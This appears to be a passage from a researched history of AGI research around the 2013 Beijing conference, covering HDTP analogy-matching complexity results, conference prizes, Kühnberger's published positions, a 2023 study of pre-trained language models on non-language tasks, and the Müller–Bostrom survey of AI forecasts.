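Besold and Robere had published these results the year before. In Beijing they asked whether a program could settle for a nearly optimal pattern. To answer this, they used a well-known problem about networks, which is to find the largest group in which every member has a direct link to every other. Earlier work had shown that even getting close to the largest group is hard. This problem can be translated into HDTP matching in a way that preserves how close an approximate answer comes to the best one, so finding a nearly optimal pattern is hard too. Unless all NP-complete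 problems have efficient algorithms, no efficient program can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best, whether that factor is two or a thousand.

This result has two limits. First, it concerns the worst case, and Besold and Robere noted that matching stays manageable when the terms are small and few reorderings are allowed, as in the atom example. Second, they looked for the most complex generalisation, on the grounds that it holds the most information, while HDTP searches for the one with the simplest substitutions. Problems that look like opposites can differ greatly in how well one can approximate them, so the theorem does not directly cover HDTP's search. The earlier finding about reordering is more serious for the method.

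Besold and Kühnberger had helped write a chapter in which the Osnabrück group hoped to build a general theory of creativity on HDTP. Besold and Robere now wrote that it was doubtful at best whether the method would work beyond small examples, and that the naive plan for a general cognitive system based on it was "almost certainly unfeasible". They recommended changing the permitted operations or the way the program represents knowledge.

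They also cited a psychological experiment in which anxious people under time pressure stopped matching complex relations and matched simple features instead. One would expect this result if reordering is the hard part, because simple features rarely require it. But stress makes people worse at many things, and the experiment did not test HDTP.

After the criticism, Besold still presented HDTP as a working system with several applications, along with some reflections on tractability, in the abstract of a talk, *Symbolic models and computational properties of constructive reasoning in cognition and creativity* (2019).

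### The prizes

*When Almost Is Not Even Close* won the prize for best student paper, which the Cognitive Science Society sponsored for the first time that year. The conference report by Kühnberger and colleagues also lists prizes for the best paper and the best idea, which the website KurzweilAI.net sponsored.

Claes Strannegård and three colleagues won best paper for work on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. The first thousand even numbers have low complexity because a short program can list them, while a thousand random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits. Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise meaning to the idea that a sequence has a pattern, but no algorithm can calculate it for every sequence. The winning paper proposed a bounded version of the measure, based on models of human thinking.

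The prize for best idea went to Bas Steunebrink, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Thórisson and two others for "Resource-Bounded Machines Are Motivated to Be Effective, Efficient, and Curious". A machine with limited time and memory has a reason to use them well. It also has a reason to explore when it has nothing urgent to do, since what it learns may let it do later tasks with less time or memory.

The conference report does not name the prize judges. This matters most for the student prize, because Besold worked at Kühnberger's institute and served on the programme committee. However, the winning paper argued that the institute's own method had serious limits, so a judge trying to promote that method would probably not have chosen it. The best paper prize went to a team with no member on the committee.

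### Safety and deep learning

No title in the volume refers to the safety of AGI, its ethics or its effects on society. One title mentions "control systems" in the engineering sense, because Nivel and Thórisson were proposing a new way to program them. The paper on resource-bounded machines is closer to the subject, since it works out which motives an AI would tend to have, as Omohundro's talk at the 2008 workshop had done. Its title makes those motives sound like virtues, though Omohundro had treated them as a danger.

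Goertzel and Wang's call for papers covered AGI's effects on society. The available records do not show whether any papers on the subject were submitted and rejected.

The Oxford meeting less than eight months earlier ran alongside a separate conference, AGI-Impacts, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised to discuss the risks and consequences of AGI. The main Oxford proceedings also included Bill Hibbard's "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". Beijing had no such companion event, and researchers who wanted to present work on risk had just had an ideal place to do so at Oxford. The gap on safety in the 2013 volume is therefore poor evidence that the AGI community, or Kühnberger, considered the subject unimportant. It does show that safety was not yet a fixed part of the programme and could disappear when nobody organised an event for it.

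Only one paper's title mentions deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Goertzel, Ted Sanders and Jade O'Neill wanted to use it for perception, find frequent patterns in its output and pass these to a system that reasons with probabilities and logic. In their report, Kühnberger and colleagues listed this among several "fresh approaches" to learning. They named Bayesian learning and kernel methods as the popular techniques missing from the session. Deep learning has since become the basis of nearly all leading AI systems, including large language models.

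## Published positions, philosophy venues and surveys of researchers

Four years before the Beijing meeting, Pascal Hitzler and Kühnberger argued in a two-page article, *Facets of Artificial General Intelligence* (2009), that the time had come for "a serious endeavor" in AGI research. The article is an opinion piece that reports no experiments, and the journal published it under the heading "for discussion".

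### The argument of 2009

Hitzler and Kühnberger used Ben Goertzel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to have some understanding and control of itself, to solve varied problems in varied settings, and to learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built. They considered generality the core of this definition. A general system would have to combine problem solving, learning, perception and action. AI researchers had models of each ability in isolation, some of them impressive, but nobody had combined them so that general intelligence emerged.

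Few AI researchers would have disputed that. The optimism was more controversial, and it rested on new methods for learning and for integrating different techniques. The table lists these methods and their role in today's general-purpose systems, which are mostly large language models.

| Method | What they hoped for in 2009 | Difficulties they admitted | Part in today's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
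| Neural networks | New designs that handle sequences and structured data | Poor memory, trouble with complex data | The basis of nearly all of them |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | One learning mechanism for games, movement and planning | Too much computation | A standard later stage of training |
| Analogy, using HDTP | One framework for many kinds of reasoning | Scaling up, large knowledge bases, learning | No direct part |
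| Neural-symbolic integration | The strengths of both approaches | Practical problems with richer logics | Loose combinations, such as models that write and run programs |
| Cognitive architectures | A model of intelligence as a whole | Each method covers only one aspect | Little direct part |

Hitzler and Kühnberger identified the right problem with neural networks: a simple network treats each input separately, so it cannot connect a word to one that came ten words earlier. They pointed to recurrent networks, which feed some of their own activity back in as input and so keep a trace of the past. The design that eventually succeeded, the transformer of 2017, lets each word in a passage draw on the others directly.

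They did not anticipate how much scale could achieve. They discuss computation in the article only as a drawback, and they did not consider that training one network on an enormous amount of text might produce many abilities at once. Hardly anyone else expected this in 2009.

Hitzler and Kühnberger's firmest claim, and the one that has held up worst, was that they found it "hard to believe" that AGI research could make significant progress without unifying neural and symbolic approaches, in theory as well as in working models. Language models have since made a great deal of progress with no such unified theory. Current systems often call on calculators, databases and other symbolic software, but a network using a tool is much less than the unification they were asking for.

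The article ends with doubts about the new methods. Like the old ones, each covered only a single aspect of intelligence, so AGI research had moved the problem of integration "to another level" without solving it. The authors did not predict whether it would be solved. In the report on the Beijing conference, Kühnberger and colleagues wrote that a new research paradigm, if its time had come, would need a thorough formal basis. They left open whether the probabilistic methods then popular in AI were a reasonable choice for AGI.

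### Language models in 2023

Kühnberger returned to the subject of general AI in a paper with three colleagues from Osnabrück. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, asked whether a network that has learned from text has an advantage on tasks that have nothing to do with language. They took four language models (T5, BART, BERT and GPT-2) and trained them further on up to three such tasks:

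- **Nested arithmetic.** The model works out expressions such as the largest of 0, 3, the smaller of 1 and 4, and the sum of 2 and 7. The answer here is 9. The real expressions run to as many as 2,000 symbols.
- **Image recognition.** The model sorts small grey pictures into ten classes, but receives each picture as a single line of pixels and has to discover the two-dimensional pattern.
- **Protein folding.** The model reads a sequence of amino acids and picks the protein's shape from 1,195 possibilities, after only about 12,000 training examples.

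| Accuracy | T5, fully retrained | Small T5, about 2% retrained | Transformers without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested arithmetic | 64.2% | 54.1% | 37.3% |
| Image recognition | 58.5% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| Protein folding | 14.2% | 12.7% | 9.0% |

In the experiment shown in the middle column, the group froze nearly everything the small model had learned from text and adjusted only the rest. The model still did better than networks trained on the task from scratch, so something in the frozen part was evidently useful for arithmetic. Ballout and colleagues concluded that learning from language gives a model general knowledge, "bringing us a step closer to general AI".

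The experiments support a smaller conclusion. The group retrained each model separately for each task, using 96,000 examples for arithmetic, and so produced several specialised models from a common starting point. The Beijing organisers defined AGI as one system that can handle tasks nobody prepared it for. The figures for transformers without pre-training also came from earlier work by other researchers, and differences in size and training may explain part of the gap. The main arithmetic comparison, 58.7% against 29.0%, used shorter expressions for the pre-trained models. Ballout and colleagues justified this by noting that length had changed T5's score by only about one point.

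The set-up also mattered. An earlier team had fully retrained GPT-2 on the same images and reached 21.0%, while the Osnabrück group reached 62.0%. The group attributed the difference to the input layer, where it had kept the values learned from text and the earlier team had started from random ones.

The four models dated from 2018 and 2019. By the time the paper came out, much larger models could attempt many tasks from written instructions alone, which was stronger evidence of generality than these experiments provided. The paper is more useful as a sign of how the work at Osnabrück had changed. In 2009 Kühnberger expected generality to come from combining methods, but in 2023 he and his co-authors looked for it inside a single network. He had not abandoned the older programme, though, since dblp lists his contribution to a 2021 volume on neural-symbolic AI.

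The 2009 article, the conference report and the 2023 paper give no date for the arrival of AGI and do not discuss its dangers. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, has a biography of Kühnberger on its website. This shows an affiliation with the foundation but is not a statement of his views.

### The Thinking Machines books

Kühnberger also influenced what others published about AGI as editor of the book series Thinking Machines. Its stated scope was theoretical research on general AI, with contributions from neuroscience, biology and cognitive science. Its authors came mostly from circles he already knew. Goertzel wrote or edited three of the first five volumes, and Ekaterina Ovchinnikova, who had worked with Kühnberger on repairing ontologies, wrote another. The fifth volume, *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* by Goertzel, Pennachin and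 Geisweiller (2014), presents a plan for building AGI at the human level and beyond.

The fourth came out a year before the Beijing conference and is the most philosophical. In *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang and Goertzel (2012) invited researchers to write about the field's basic problems for readers outside it. Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti argued that general intelligence requires consciousness. Richard Loosemore asked what would count as an explanation of consciousness, and Joscha Bach argued that a model of intelligence has to include emotion. The editors chose the plural "foundations" because the field had no single accepted theory. They thought its researchers were united in treating intelligence as one problem that they could attack directly.

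Kühnberger co-wrote *Theory Blending as a Framework for Creativity in Systems for General Intelligence* (Martinez et al., 2012) with Maricarmen Martínez, Tarek Besold, Helmar Gust and three others. The chapter proposed to explain creativity through ordinary mental operations such as analogy, generalisation and the blending of concepts. Its main example was the complex plane, which mathematicians obtained by treating numbers that involve the square root of −1 as points on a flat surface. Neither arithmetic nor geometry alone contains this idea. The complex plane is a harder test of blending than a concept such as "houseboat", because it has to obey the rules of both arithmetic and geometry. Besold and Robere criticised the chapter's programme a year later.

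The editorship shows that Kühnberger wanted theoretical and philosophical work on AGI to have an outlet. It does not mean he shared Chella and Manzotti's view of consciousness, for instance, or endorsed Goertzel's plan.

### Besold on AI as a science

Another chapter in the same volume connects it to a dispute at the Beijing conference. Nicholas Cassimatis, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued there that researchers can do excellent work by the usual standards of cognitive science without getting any closer to understanding intelligence. A linguist, for example, may accurately predict which sentences people accept as grammatical without ever asking how a brain could do the necessary computation in a second or two. Cassimatis wanted a separate "intelligence science" with its own standards, and in another paper that year he argued that human-level AI had to be an "extraordinary science".

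Besold (2013) replied to that second paper in the four-page *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Must Be a Science*. Cassimatis had complained that AI researchers spend too much effort proving that their methods are correct or optimal, when people manage without being either. Besold agreed that people fall short of logic and probability theory, but objected to using these as the standard and suggested measuring machines against actual human performance instead. He recommended psychometric AI, Selmer Bringsjord's approach, which counts an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established and validated tests of intelligence. He also cited his 2012 paper with Kühnberger on definitions of rationality that fit human behaviour better.

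Cassimatis also objected that psychologists study one ability at a time and average their results over many people, which hides how any individual thinks. Besold replied, wrongly, that an average is trivially one possible individual. If each person learns a task in one sudden jump, but at different moments, the average shows a smooth improvement that nobody experienced. A machine built to match that curve would learn unlike any of those people. Besold's other answer, that researchers can adjust a general finding to a particular person's circumstances, is better.

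Besold's demand for measurable progress has held up better than his choice of psychometric AI, which has a weakness he did not discuss. Psychologists validate intelligence tests on people. A person who does well on one usually does well at many other things, but a machine may not, especially if its designers had the test in mind or its training data included similar questions. Language models have since made this a practical problem, and in 2026 the AGI Society still found no generally accepted test.

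### The PT-AI conferences

The main meetings on the philosophy of AI in these years were the "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" conferences (PT-AI), which the philosopher Vincent C. Müller began in Thessaloniki in October 2011. PT-AI's list of the 30 committee members for that first conference includes Nick Bostrom, Aaron Sloman and Stan Franklin, but not Kühnberger. Franklin had co-edited the first AGI proceedings, so the two communities had some people in common.

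The second PT-AI conference took place in Oxford on 21 and 22 September 2013, seven weeks after Beijing. Its keynote speakers included Stuart Russell, Daniel Dennett and Luciano Floridi, and its themes ranged from consciousness to the ethics of robots and superintelligence. According to PT-AI's *Submission* page, the organisers accepted 34 of 103 submissions after anonymous review. One was a talk by Besold and Robere on tractability and approximation, close to the subject of their prizewinning paper in Beijing. The talk became a chapter in the conference volume, according to dblp's *2nd PT-AI 2013*.

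PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) does not list Kühnberger as a speaker, session chair or poster author, and its *General Information* does not list him among the seven invited speakers for the third conference, in Leeds in 2017. He may still have attended either meeting or reviewed abstracts for it, because these lists leave out reviewers and ordinary audience members. They also do not cover other venues, such as the separate conferences on computing and philosophy.

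Judging by these lists, Osnabrück was linked to PT-AI through Besold. Kühnberger wrote about philosophical problems, including the liar sentence in his thesis and counterfactuals in his Beijing paper, but he used formal methods and submitted the Beijing paper to an AGI conference.

### What PT-AI and AGI participants expected

Shortly before the Beijing meeting, in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in the 2011 PT-AI conference, participants in the AGI and AGI-Impacts conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited living authors in AI. The AGI group was therefore drawn from the Oxford conferences rather than the Beijing one. Kühnberger had a paper at the Oxford conference, but the answers were anonymous,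 so any response from him can't be identified.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the term AGI, which they thought would associate their survey with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They then estimated how soon afterwards machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

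| | PT-AI | AGI | Greek association | Most cited authors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 43 of 88 (49%) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 170 of 549 (31%) |
| 10% chance by (median) | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance by (median) | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance by (median) | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Chance of far surpassing humans within 30 years afterwards (median) | 60% | 90% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
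| Extremely good outcome (mean) | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Bad outcome on balance (mean) | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Existential catastrophe (mean) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

No title in the Beijing proceedings mentions safety, although participants at the previous conference in the series had, on average, put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in four. That was three times the probability given by the most cited authors, and the participants also expected high-level machine intelligence about a decade earlier. Their estimates may partly reflect the setting, since they had just attended an event where the risks of AGI were a main topic. However, only seven of the 111 had come for AGI-Impacts alone, so visitors from outside the AGI community can't account for the result.

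The groups agreed more about methods. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures, compared with 40% for neural networks, 36% for large datasets and 21% for logic-based systems. Hitzler and Kühnberger's hopes for cognitive architectures were thus fairly typical of respondents. The groups differed widely only on whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose.

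The pooled figures should be read with caution because AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs, while the other three groups' medians lie between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom also counted people who belonged to several groups once in each group. The medians exclude anyone who answered "never", as 4% did for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance.

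Self-selection is a more serious problem. People who attend an AGI conference already take the goal seriously, and people who consider the subject misguided may not answer a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first PT-AI conference, refused to take part and called the survey biased. To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email. Three answered. They gave no sign of expecting later dates than the other respondents, but three people are too few to show whether non-respondents differed. The low response from the Greek association makes its results especially uncertain.

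Opinion in late 2026 remains divided, though even cautious forecasters can give dates similar to those of the AGI participants in 2012. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a discussion that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. The AGI group had given an even chance of reaching a less demanding milestone by that year. Patel and Erdil are only two individuals, so their views cannot replace a new survey of the same groups.
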